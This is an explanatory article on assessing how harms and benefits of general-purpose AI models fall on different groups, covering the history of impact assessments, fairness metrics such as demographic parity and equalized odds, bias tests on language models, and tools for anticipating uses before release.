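# Distributional impact assessment for general-purpose AI models

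## What a distributional impact assessment does and why it assumes a known use

A distributional impact assessment studies how the harms and benefits of a project fall on different groups of people. Governments use it mostly for taxes and social benefits. For example, a finance ministry planning to raise fuel duty may want to know how much the increase will cost poor and rich households, and whether some of them need compensation. The European Commission's *Better assessing the distributional impact of Member States’ policies* (2022), a guide for EU governments, limits the assessment to income because income is much easier to quantify than, say, equality of opportunity. A broader assessment also counts other gains and losses, such as learning something or being refused a job.

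Established methods of impact assessment start from a project that somebody can describe. That is difficult for general-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks and go into many products, because some companies release these models before anyone knows most of their uses.

### The parts of an impact assessment

Distributional assessment is one type of impact assessment. An impact assessment is a structured study of how a proposed action would affect people and their surroundings, carried out while someone can still change or drop the proposal.

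*Assembling Accountability*, a report from the New York research institute Data & Society, describes a clear municipal example of an impact assessment. In 2016, the city council of Menlo Park, California, had to decide whether to let a property company, Sobato Corp., build a large mixed-use development near the city centre. The council commissioned a study of the fiscal effects from a consultancy, BAE Urban Economics. The consultants were assessing a definite project. They reviewed the city's past accounts, looked at similar developments in similar cities, and estimated costs and revenues with and without the development. They measured effects on schools, street safety and jobs by their impact on the city's budget, so that the council could compare them. The city published the study on its website. Residents who disliked the outcome had no redress except to vote the council out at the next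 election.

Most impact assessments include a trigger, a description of the project, a list of the groups it will affect, an estimate of the effects, some consultation, a plan to reduce the harm, and a body that can hold the assessor to account. Data & Society's researchers compared five kinds of assessment (fiscal, environmental, human rights, data protection and privacy) and identified ten components, among them the legal authority behind the process, public access to the result and the independence of the assessors. They use the sociologist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an "actor", who must explain and justify its conduct, and a "forum", which can question the actor and pass judgement, with possible consequences. Menlo Park's council was such a forum, whereas a company that studies its own product and keeps the result to itself lacks one, even if the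 study is good.

### From environmental law to algorithms

Impact assessment comes from American environmental law. According to ACUS's *National Environmental Policy Act*, an entry in a US government sourcebook on administrative procedure, the act was the first federal statute to use the "impact statement". Under the current text in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, a federal agency that proposes a major action with significant environmental effects must write a "detailed statement". The statement must cover the reasonably foreseeable effects, unavoidable harm, alternatives (including doing nothing) and any irreversible commitment of resources. The agency must first ask other agencies with relevant expertise for comments, and it must make the statement public. Congress added the words "reasonably foreseeable" in 2023. The version in force from 1970 required the statement to cover "the environmental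 impact of the proposed action". Both versions require a proposed action, although agencies can assess a broad programme first and its separate projects later.

Privacy law adopted impact assessments but made them less strict. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires US federal agencies to assess any new or altered process that handles personal information, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a similar assessment from organisations whose data processing puts people's rights at high risk. A US agency that assesses its own privacy practices also decides whether its assessment is adequate, whereas an environmental regulator is independent of the company that wants to build.

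Impact assessments were later extended to algorithms. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group, proposed an "algorithmic impact assessment" for public bodies that buy automated decision systems. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence*, the aim was to help communities judge the claims made for these systems and decide whether their use was appropriate. Canada's federal government turned the idea into a questionnaire with 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation. Each project's score determines its level of oversight.

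Many others followed. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) gathered 181 documents and kept the 38 that explained how to assess an AI system. Sixteen came from universities, nine from public bodies, five each from companies and civil society, and three from standards and professional bodies. The documents vary considerably in detail but tend towards one procedure, which the review condenses into a generic model. The person responsible first records the system's purpose, technical description and intended benefits. The next steps are to identify the affected groups, their representatives and the likely issues, choose a way to measure each issue, collect data, mitigate the issues, publish the assessment, and monitor the system. Monitoring can restart the process.

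An assessment therefore starts by asking what the system is for, and every later step depends on the answer. Stahl and colleagues report a warning that the open nature of AI as a general-purpose technology makes its consequences hard to predict. But they stopped collecting documents in September 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and most of the templates they reviewed were designed for assessing a particular system. Two other findings limit what anyone can claim for these assessments, even when a system's use is known. The documents rarely mention any penalty for failing to do an assessment, and the review found it unclear whether doing one produces the benefits that the templates promise.

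### The distributional question as a sum

Suppose an assessor wants to know how a model affects one group of people, taking all its uses together. Let *n(g,u)* be the number of people in group *g* whom use *u* reaches, and let *v(g,u)* be the average net effect of that use on each of them. The effect on the group is then

E(g) = Σ n(g,u) × v(g,u), summed over all uses u.

A use can reach people who never touch the model. An applicant whose CV an employer's software sorts is one of them.

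In a hypothetical example, employers use a model to screen job applicants, and it wrongly rejects 10% of applicants from group X and 15% from group Y. Each wrongly rejected applicant loses 5 units of welfare. Schools use the same model as a tutor, and pupils in both groups gain 1 unit each.

| Group and use | Screening | Tutoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 1,000 applicants, 200 pupils | 1,000 × 10% × −5 = −500 | 200 × 1 = +200 | −300 |
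| Y: 1,000 applicants, 200 pupils | 1,000 × 15% × −5 = −750 | 200 × 1 = +200 | −550 |
| Y: 200 applicants, 1,000 pupils | 200 × 15% × −5 = −150 | 1,000 × 1 = +1,000 | +850 |

The model is the same in the second and third rows, and in both it wrongly rejects Y's applicants 50% more often than X's. Yet Y moves from 250 units behind X to 1,150 ahead because the use mix, the share of each kind of use in all use within the group, has changed. If X's result stays the same and Y's total stays at 1,200 people, Y does worse than X only when employers screen more than about 857 of those people. Error rates alone, however precisely measured, therefore don't show which group does better.

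The total also hides individual losses. In the third row, 30 people still lose 5 units each, and the pupils' small gains don't compensate them. The result depends on the baseline too, because an effect is the difference from what would have happened otherwise. The table assumes that without the model no applicant would have been wrongly rejected. If human recruiters would have wrongly rejected 12% of each group, then with 1,000 applicants and 200 pupils in each, X ends at +300 and Y at +50, so both groups gain from a model that looked harmful to both. A plain sum also leaves out interactions between uses (the tutoring might change who applies for the jobs). The European Commission advises governments to assess packages of reforms together for much the same reason.

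For a tax reform, officials can fill in most of this. The law fixes who pays and how much, and household data show how many people are in each position. A microsimulation model applies the old and new rules to those households and compares their incomes. The European Commission uses the EU's model, EUROMOD, to assess selected national reforms, according to its *Distributional Impact Assessment*. Regulation is harder to assess, even though the policy is also known. According to the Commission's guide, the effect of a new energy efficiency standard, for example, is often less straightforward to gauge in advance. The use and public reporting of distributional impact assessments also vary substantially between member states, according to FBK-IRVAPP's *Distributional Impact Assessment*, an Italian research institute's outline of a study for the Commission.

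### Impacts and harms

The 5 units in the example are invented. In a real assessment, people have to agree on how much harm a wrongful rejection does, or on something measurable that can stand in for that harm. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) identifies this as a general weakness of impact assessments. It argues that an "impact" is a measure institutions agree on so that they can act together. The measure is a proxy for harm, and may be a poor one. Environmental assessors estimate how much pollution a project will add to a river, but not how much illness it will cause among the people who drink from it. In a hiring example from Data & Society, the impact might be a gap in error rates between men and women, while the harm is unfair exclusion from the job.

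Metcalf and colleagues give two cases. The first is a 2018 assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar by a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility. About 650,000 Rohingya had fled a conflict there that the platform was accused of inflaming. The consultants worked faithfully through the internationally recognised rights and found actual impacts on security, privacy and freedom of expression. Their report mentions genocide twice but, according to Metcalf and colleagues, never mentions the refugee crisis. The second case is a risk score that helped staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It predicted whether someone would refer a child again and whether the county would place the child in foster care. Both outcomes are actions that people and agencies take in response to a family, so such data miss a child whose suffering nobody reports.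 Virginia Eubanks, whose study of the system Metcalf and colleagues draw on, found that defining maltreatment by these outcomes was the main source of the system's racial bias.

Two cases chosen for their failures cannot show how wide the gap usually is, but the logical point behind them is stronger. To know that an assessment has found the relevant harms, one must know that it has detected the possible harms, and the way to detect those is to do an assessment. Metcalf and colleagues call this circularity the "assessor's regress". In their view, it can end in a legitimate forum where regulators, companies, independent investigators and the affected communities agree that the list of harms is adequate, but more measurement will not end it. They accept that institutions need proxies and want them kept as close to the harm as possible.

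Error rates are also a poor proxy because, as Data & Society points out, a system can do harm while working exactly as specified. For example, accurate facial recognition can deter people from attending a protest. The *v* in the formula therefore has to include effects that error counts miss. Consulting affected communities can help, but this also depends on a known use. An employer can consult its applicants about a screening tool, but it is hard to say which communities to consult about a model without a settled use.

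### General-purpose models and the value chain

EU law defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many kinds of downstream system (reproduced in the law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act unpacked #7*, 2024). One model can be the building block of hundreds of single-purpose systems (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, *The value chain of general-purpose AI*, 2023).

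The value chain consists of all the organisations involved in making a model and bringing it to the people it affects. Suppliers provide data and computing power. The developer trains the model and makes it available. A product builder turns it into a product such as recruitment software, and a deployer, such as an employer, uses that software on applicants. CERRE (2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, identifies three of these layers in the EU's AI Act, which places separate duties on model providers (the developers), system providers (the product builders) and deployers. The Act originally placed the main responsibility on system providers because they can state a system's intended purpose. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models when ChatGPT and similar products appeared during the negotiations.

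When a developer releases a model, it knows little of the formula. It can guess at some of the uses and forbid others, but it does not know *n*, the number of people in each group whom each use will reach. It may learn something about *n* later, depending on how it distributes the model. The Bennett School's *The AI Value Chain* (2025), a Cambridge concept note, distinguishes open models from those that customers reach through an API, which lets their software send requests to the developer's machines. The developer at least handles the requests that come through an API, but it does not handle requests to an open model that people run on their own machines.

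The developer knows part of *v*. It can test how often the model wrongly rejects a CV from each group, given an assumed set of instructions and CVs. It does not know how much a rejection harms the applicant, or how well the employer's recruiters did before. Even the error rate may not hold in the deployed product, because product builders adapt the model with their own instructions and further training. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) concludes from this that tests of a model in isolation "cannot adequately surface concrete harms", which arise from the combination of model and application. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, similarly argues that evaluation has to track the actual deployment, because new tools or instructions can change what a deployed system is able to do. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) lists an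 "incomplete usage definition" as a risk in its own right.

The conclusion about isolated tests is a little too sweeping for the invented example. A developer that finds error rates of 10% for X and 15% for Y has learned something useful: if employers screen with the model in roughly this way, an applicant from Y runs a greater risk of error than one from X. But neither the developer nor anyone further down the chain knows how Y fares overall. An employer that counts its applicants and studies its rejections will know only its own small share of the screening column, while the schools have the figures for the tutoring column. To get Y's total, somebody would have to collect the figures from all of them, using the same group definitions throughout.

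## What can be measured on a model before its uses are known

Developers can test a model for unequal treatment before anyone has built a product on it. They give it many inputs that differ in a sign of group membership, such as a name, and report the results for each group separately instead of as one average. These disaggregated results help estimate *v* in the formula above, but only to the extent that the test resembles the eventual use.

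### Stereotype questions, name swaps and languages

The simplest tests are question sets about stereotypes. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025) uses questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" with two possible answers, "women" and "men". A language model produces text by giving every possible next word a probability, so testers can read off the probability of each answer. Some of the probability goes to words that don't answer the question, so testers rescale the two figures to add up to 1 and then take the difference. If a model gives "women" 0.39 and "men" 0.11, the rescaled probabilities are 0.39 / 0.50 = 0.78 and 0.11 / 0.50 = 0.22, and the gap is 0.56. A gap of zero would mean that both answers are equally likely. This example is invented, but 0.78 and 0.22 are the average probabilities that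 Llama 3.1, a small open model, gave to the stereotypical answer and the other answer over the whole test set.

Other sets test whether a stereotype makes a model misread a sentence. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun refers to the physician, whether it is "he" or "she". Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, subtracted the probability a model assigns to the right answer with "she" from the probability it assigns with "he". A model that gives "physician" a probability of 0.9 with "he" and 0.6 with "she" scores 0.3 on this item.

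Name-swap tests come closer to a real decision. Social scientists have long sent employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and researchers now do the same to models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, took 12 CVs, 12 credit files and 12 descriptions of emergency patients, all without names, and tested each with 40 names that signal a race and a gender. Five recent models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each file from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked files in groups of four. Since only the name changes, a consistent difference in treatment must come from the name, but not necessarily from race alone, because names also hint at social class.

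Dialect can signal a speaker's group without naming it. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Hofmann and colleagues that models openly made positive statements about African Americans but associated highly negative attitudes with them when only dialect revealed their race. Training on human feedback, a common way to make models behave acceptably, appeared to widen this gap. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can also recommend less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalised dialects.

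To measure accuracy by language, a tester asks a model the same questions in several languages and reports the share of right answers in each. Models already perform worse for speakers of languages with little training text, as Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) note in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, and these users may also find it harder to improve their prompts by trial and error. Of these tests, accuracy by language probably depends least on a particular use, because a model that handles a language poorly will serve its speakers worse at most tasks. The harm still varies by task, since a wrong medical instruction is more serious than a clumsy email.

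### How the design of a test changes its result

Name-swap tests have produced contradictory results, sometimes for the same model. Lukk lists eight earlier studies. Two found that models favoured women or minorities, four found the opposite, and in two the direction varied. In one of the mixed studies, by Nghiem and colleagues, the models preferred female names when choosing from a set of job candidates, but gave women lower salaries than equally qualified men when setting pay for one candidate at a time.

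Lukk suspected that the format of the question explained much of this, and tested 14 models on 600 appeals for financial help. The appeals varied the claimant's race, gender and reason for needing money. Minority claimants did slightly better when the models rated appeals one at a time, but some minority groups did slightly worse when the models ranked appeals side by side. When the models had to divide $10,000 between appeals that were identical except for the names, they mostly split it equally. When the appeals also told different stories, which made the test less obvious, the gap between racial groups grew from $36 to $121.

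Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests, and did not find it. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. The candidate listed first, however, gained 0.11 of a place in the ranking. They estimate that this is larger than any demographic difference in the rankings, but the data can't establish that it is. In hiring, the test was sensitive enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one in Lukk's study, but in lending and triage it was not.

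Another weakness of stereotype questions is that a high score may show mainly that a model reasons well. BBQ, a widely used set, gives a little information about people and asks a question that invites a stereotyped answer. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 benchmarks, found that models' ranking by accuracy on BBQ resembled their ranking on reasoning tests more than their ranking on other bias tests. The most advanced models now score near the maximum on many tests of recognising stereotypes, according to *StereoTales* (2026), yet harmful associations still appear in their open-ended writing. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) turned BBQ's questions into story prompts and got results inconsistent with the multiple-choice version. Stories are closer to what people ask of these models, but they are harder to score because a text can mention a stereotype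 without endorsing it. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) notes that bias tests can have difficulty making that distinction.

### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Even a well-designed test needs a rule for deciding which differences are unfair. For yes-or-no decisions, one common rule is demographic parity, which requires the same share of each group to get a yes. Another is equalized odds, which takes account of who is qualified. Among qualified people, the share who get a yes (the true positive rate) must be the same in each group, and so must the share among unqualified people (the false positive rate). With D = 1 for a yes and Q = 1 for a qualified person, the two rules are

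Demographic parity: P(D = 1 | X) = P(D = 1 | Y)

Equalized odds requires that P(D = 1 | Q = q, X) = P(D = 1 | Q = q, Y) for both q = 0 and q = 1.

Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from group X are qualified but only 30 of 100 from group Y, perhaps because Y had worse schools. A model passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the others in both groups, so equalized odds holds. It passes 48 + 4 = 52 people from X and 24 + 7 = 31 from Y, so demographic parity fails. An employer filling a technical post may defend this result, but a training scheme meant to make up for bad schools would have more trouble doing so.

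Earlier research established that, for models with a single use, several such rules cannot all hold at once under realistic conditions, even approximately. Anthis and colleagues claim that general-purpose language models cannot satisfy even one non-trivial rule.

### The argument against a fair general-purpose model

An old remedy for discrimination is to withhold the sensitive attribute. A lender, for example, can delete the gender column from its data. This may not satisfy the people affected. When a group of married couples noticed that the Apple Card gave each wife a much lower credit limit than her husband, Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on gender. Text has no such column to delete. Anthis and colleagues imagine a story about Alice, who grew up in Portugal and therefore had an easy time in South America. If Portugal is removed, the reader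 no longer learns why the trip was easy. Pronouns, dialect and the choice of language also contain clues, and models can guess an author's age, location and gender from Reddit posts.

This rules out only one kind of fairness, and a fairly weak one. An evaluator can still test whether gender changes a credit decision by changing the applicant's name and comparing the model's answers.

Anthis and colleagues next consider the people who produce the content a system draws on. A search engine can treat San Francisco's coffee shops fairly by giving them equitable exposure. But if a user asks a model how coffee beans are roasted, the model may answer without sending anyone to the websites the information came from. Equal exposure is then meaningless as a standard, because no website gets any. A distributional assessment could still count the loss to the websites' owners, because they are a group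 that this use of the model affects.

The argument depends mainly on the number of different requirements. A model that predicts reoffending usually serves one jurisdiction, where officials can check it against the local population. A general-purpose model has no such target population. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Lechner and colleagues that no non-trivial model can be fair across all the populations it might be used on. The requirements of different uses also conflict. A lender may want a model to ignore gender, but someone drafting an email about a dispute between male and female colleagues may need the model to consider it, and medical treatment can depend on whether a patient is pregnant. Removing gender to suit the lender would harm the other two uses.

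The sensitive attributes then multiply the work. Five attributes, such as race, gender, age, religion and disability, can occur in 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations. With ten populations and fifty uses, that makes 15,500 things to check. This part of the argument rests on how much work testing takes, so easier testing would weaken it. More testing would not overcome Lechner's result or the conflict between uses. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and leave open how far a model could partially satisfy a fairness rule.

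### How two fair components make an unfair system

The remaining step, which Anthis and colleagues take from Dwork and Ilvento, concerns products that combine several models. Dwork and Ilvento showed in 2019 that fair components do not guarantee a fair system. Suppose an employer uses one model to screen CVs and another for cover letters. All 200 applicants are qualified, so demographic parity and equalized odds both require equal pass rates across groups.

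| Group | Pass on CV | Pass on letter | Pass on both | Pass on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: 100 applicants | 50 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Y: 100 applicants | 50 | 50 | 10 | 90 |

Each model passes half of each group and is fair by either rule. But if the employer interviews only people who pass both, 40% of X and 10% of Y get an interview, because the people who pass one model are mostly the same people who pass the other in X, but mostly different people in Y. This may be because many people in Y are immigrants, and the older ones have long careers but write less fluently in the new language, while the younger ones write more fluently but have shorter careers. If the employer instead interviews everyone who passes at least one model, 60% of X and 90% of Y get an interview. Which group loses therefore depends on the employer's rule, and neither developer could have discovered this by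 testing its own model more carefully, though a test of the whole system would show it immediately.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests models on hiring, lending and triage, collects both a yes-or-no decision and a score, because scores can differ between groups even when decisions look equal. If everyone in group X scores 80 and everyone in group Y scores 70, everyone passes with a pass mark of 60. But an employer with few places who picks the highest scorers will take only people from X.

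Two groups can have the same average score and still receive unequal shares of a limited resource. If three applicants from group X score 9, 5 and 1, and three from group Y all score 5, the averages are equal, but a single vacancy goes to the applicant from X who scored 9. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, examined ten models on two allocation tasks and found that common bias measures, which compare average performance or the distribution of predictions, did not reliably capture disparities in who received the resource.

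### Does bias in a base model predict bias in an application?

Early research on how often general tests mislead was discouraging. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) compared bias in word embeddings, an older technique that represents words as lists of numbers, with bias in applications that used them. Across hundreds of trained models, it found no correlation that held for all tasks and languages. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) tested five language models and found that some general measures tracked bias in an occupation task closely, while others tracked it weakly.

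The "bias transfer hypothesis", named by Steed and colleagues in 2022, is the idea that biases from a model's first training reappear in its applications. Like most studies of the period, theirs found little support for it in models trained further for a task. Part of the problem was that studies often measured different things in the model and in its applications. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated a comparison by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, this time with matching measures. Bias in the embeddings then predicted bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to, but not in detecting hate speech.

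Results for newer models are more varied. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested four open models on sentences like the one about the physician. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male, first using the raw probabilities of the possible answers and then using a written prompt, sometimes with examples. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. On BBQ questions, the lower bound of the correlation was 0.98 for age but only 0.42 for nationality. Because both sides of the comparison used the same test data and scoring, the high correlations show only that a bias usually survives prompting, not that a model with this bias will treat job applicants unequally.

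To test the link, Arzaghi and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 to give more balanced answers to stereotype questions. They then trained the original and the altered version to predict from personal data whether somebody has a job, earns more than $50,000 or is a good credit risk. The last three rows below give the difference between women and men in the share of favourable predictions, which is zero under demographic parity.

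| Measure for Llama 3.1 | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on stereotype questions | 0.560 | 0.059 |
| Employment | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| Income | 0.308 | 0.303 |
| Credit | 0.050 | 0.118 |

Removing nine-tenths of the stereotype gap hardly affected the employment and income results, and made the credit result worse. But in the wider experiment, which covered three models, three tasks and three fairness measures, 23 of 27 disparities shrank, some by half. A model's stereotype gap is therefore linked to disparities in its applications, but the size of the gap is a poor guide to the size of the disparity in a given application.

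A test that looks less like the application can even give better scores to models that behave worse in use. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism and racism in people. They also had the models write reference letters for men and women, and recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to American cities. Models with better questionnaire scores tended to do worse on these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, got a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth. Jung and colleagues suspect that blunt questions about sensitive topics trigger safeguards that a request for a letter does not.

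Lum and colleagues had found something similar with older models. They compared three artificial tests with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one looked least biased on all the artificial tests. It looked least biased on only two of the nine measurements from the realistic tasks, where chance alone would predict about three. Results from the realistic tasks hardly agreed with one another either, so a developer may not be able to rely on one good test to cover many uses.

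Results carry over much better when the task stays the same. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) swapped the names of politicians, parties, companies and news outlets in both artificial and real texts. The models had to judge, for instance, whether a text was favourable to its subject. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the correlations between bias scores from the two kinds of text ranged from 0.88 to 0.98. This makes it plausible that the results of a test on invented CVs will hold for real ones, provided that the employer gives the model the same task as the tester did. The study does not prove this, because it did not cover job applicants.

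### Certificates and warnings

Certifying a model as fair for all uses would require results for every use, every population and every combination with other components, and Anthis and colleagues give good reasons to think that nobody can provide this. A warning requires much less evidence. If a model consistently gives the same CV a lower rating under Black names, an employer who plans to rate CVs with it has a reason to test its own version first. The argument against certification does not rule out such warnings, and Anthis and colleagues expect fairness tests to remain important.

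However, warnings can be false. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, a change of wording seemed to lower the ratings of applicants with Black names by 0.32 points. But those names were on different CVs from the White names, and when the researchers separated the effect of race from that of the CV, the difference shrank to 0.01. They recommend using several formats, and planting a disparity of known size to check that the test can detect it.

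A finding of no difference needs at least as much care. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test shortlisted applicants with Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than those with White names, with a margin of error from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. That difference is not statistically significant, but if employers screened a million Black applicants with such models, a gap of 0.5 points would keep 5,000 of them off shortlists. Before release, a developer doesn't know whether its model will screen a thousand applicants or a million. Vohra and Ravikiran warn against treating their result as certification that the models are fair.

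Anthis and colleagues want developers to share information on how people use their models and how the models respond, so that outsiders can design realistic tests for uses that nobody has tested. They also call for tests that link a particular use to a particular harm, designed with help from the people affected. They propose having AI systems generate test cases and grade the answers, because people can't write enough of these tests by hand. They suggest that one model might eventually check another's output against the fairness standard for the use at hand.

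They recognise that the grader may be biased too. *StereoTales* compared models' ratings of how harmful various associations are with the ratings of 247 people in the UK. Education, employment status and income level were among the attributes for which models most often generated harmful associations and most underestimated the harm. An AI grader could therefore miss some of the differences between rich and poor that a distributional assessment is supposed to find.

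### Fairness as equality of chances

More tests will not help much if testers leave unclear what counts as unfair. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, propose a principle from political philosophy, fair equality of chances. People who are equally deserving should face the same prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their morally arbitrary traits. Deservingness can rest on need, rights or merit. Formally, a system is fair if

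F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

for every level of deservingness *d* and any two sets of arbitrary traits *s* and *s′*, where *F* is the distribution of the benefit or harm *b* that the system produces. Testers who use this definition have to state which benefit or harm they measure, which factors justify a difference, and which do not.

Both earlier rules are special cases of this formula. If the benefit is a place on the shortlist and *d* records whether the applicant is qualified, the formula gives equalized odds. If everyone counts as equally deserving, *d* drops out and the formula gives demographic parity. People who disagree about the 52 passes for X and 31 for Y in the earlier example are therefore disagreeing about whether qualifications should count.

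Truong and colleagues use the principle to examine three existing measures of stereotyping in generated text. One counts words that mark a group as different from the supposed norm, another compares how positive the texts about different groups are, and the third scores their emotional vocabulary. All three are based on the assumption that every group should be treated the same, although a story about an exhausting job may reasonably sound less cheerful than one about an easy job. Their scales are not comparable, and none has a threshold above which a difference matters.

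Such thresholds depend on the use. Truong and colleagues suggest that a general assistant might acceptably produce offensive content 1% of the time, while the same rate could rule out releasing a mental health service. The factors that might justify unequal service also depend on the use. A paid subscription may seem to justify better service, but poorer people are less likely to have one. Truong and colleagues want testers to consider how common and severe each harm is, and how it falls on different groups, when deciding what to measure first.

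The principle can make a test result easier to apply correctly, but it doesn't remove the problem of unknown uses. A developer could report, for example, that it measured the chance of reaching a shortlist, and that it treated qualifications as a justified reason for differences and race as an arbitrary one. It could add that it assumed an employer who ranks English CVs with no other model involved. An employer that screens CVs in Polish, or combines the ranking with a video interview, would then know that it needs its own test.

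## Anticipating uses and affected people before release

Before a developer can test its model for a use such as screening CVs in Polish, it must think of that use and the people it will affect. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) points out that evidence from actual use arrives too late to guide the model's development. To list likely uses and affected people in advance, the developer can draw on published research, ask the public to imagine the future, take suggestions from a language model, or fill in an assessment template.

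### Harm taxonomies

A harm taxonomy is a list of the harms a technology might cause, grouped by type. Researchers usually compile it from earlier literature. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) sorts the risks and harms discussed in 167 papers into 14 categories and maps these onto three levels: individuals, society and the biosphere.

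A developer can go through such a list without a particular use in mind, so a taxonomy is easy to apply to a general-purpose model. But it contains only what researchers have already written about. The papers in this case were in English, almost all academic, and published by the end of 2023. Many dealt with bias and discrimination, while few focused on overdependence on AI. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues warn that a topic may be important even if few papers in their collection cover it.

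A category such as discrimination also doesn't identify who will lose. In the screening and tutoring example, the developer could use it as a reminder that *v* might differ between groups X and Y, but would still have to think of both uses and would learn nothing about *n*.

### Stories written by the public

Scenario writing starts from people's own lives. In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) gave participants in the United States a short description of what chatbots can and cannot do, with a screenshot of ChatGPT's start page. Each participant wrote a short story about a chatbot's future impact, good or bad, and explained why that impact mattered to them. The researchers recruited 135 people online and kept 106 stories, after removing those that were off topic or had apparently been written with AI.

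Fifty-one of the stories were about private everyday life, 21 about business, 15 about creative work, nine about medicine and six about education, with a few on law, politics and science. Some of the business stories described recruiters who screen applicants with a chatbot. Forty-seven stories described benefits to individuals and 40 described harms to individuals, but 26 described harms to society and only five described benefits to society.

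These counts reflect what came to mind when people had just seen a screenshot of ChatGPT, so they shouldn't be read as a forecast of how common each use will be. A use that appears in one story may reach more people than a use that appears in twenty. Data on actual use can correct the proportions later. The stories are more useful for finding uses and concerns that a developer might not have considered. For example, one participant described AI as a threat to religion.

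An earlier study of the news industry shows that the impacts people anticipate depend on their role. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) collected 119 usable stories about the risks of generative AI from EU residents, of whom 35 were news consumers, 41 were content creators (such as journalists and copywriters) and 43 were technology developers. The researchers identified fifty specific impacts in the stories. Consumers wrote more about well-being, content creators about media quality, and developers about security.

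The consumers' stories contained 33 of the 50 impacts, the developers' 30 and the content creators' 26. Chance may explain part of the difference, because each group wrote only about 40 stories. A company that asked only developers would have missed 20 of the impacts, including addiction and lost revenue for news organisations, and one that asked only content creators would have missed 24.

All three groups missed the environmental costs of AI, which experts regularly list, possibly because the instructions directed attention to the news. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that scenario writing should complement expert assessment, and that somebody still has to check whether the stories are plausible.

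### Tools that propose uses and harms

A language model can produce examples much faster than a panel. Buçinca and colleagues published AHA!, an early tool that uses a language model this way, in 2023. According to Kieslich and colleagues, its user first describes how a system will be deployed and defines the potential risks. The tool then helps to map the people affected and the concrete impacts on them. The developer of a general-purpose model lacks the description of deployment that the tool requires.

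*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for people who build applications by writing prompts, the instructions that tell a language model what to do. If somebody writes a prompt for an English-to-French translator, for example, the tool compares it with news reports in a database of AI incidents and displays the most similar ones. A language model then suggests possible uses of the translator, the people each use would affect, and the harms they might suffer. The user can edit these suggestions and add others.

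Wang and colleagues first discussed the tool's design with ten Google employees. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered potential harms while writing prompts, but none of the other six did. In a later study with 42 people, participants became better at identifying harms on their own after using the tool, and they paid more attention to end users and people affected indirectly. The tool can therefore help someone building a product around a particular prompt, but a developer about to release a general-purpose model has no single prompt to enter.

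*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes ExploreGen as a tool that generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories of the EU's AI Act. But a plausible use may not be common, and a longer list doesn't help the developer decide which uses matter most.

Some prompts specify the impact in advance, so the model has no chance to discover it. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) prompts a language model to write a story of about 300 words, set in 2029, about a specific harm that generative AI does in the news. Kieslich and colleagues gave people a similar task, but those writers had to think of an impact themselves. The model's story can make an already identified harm vivid.

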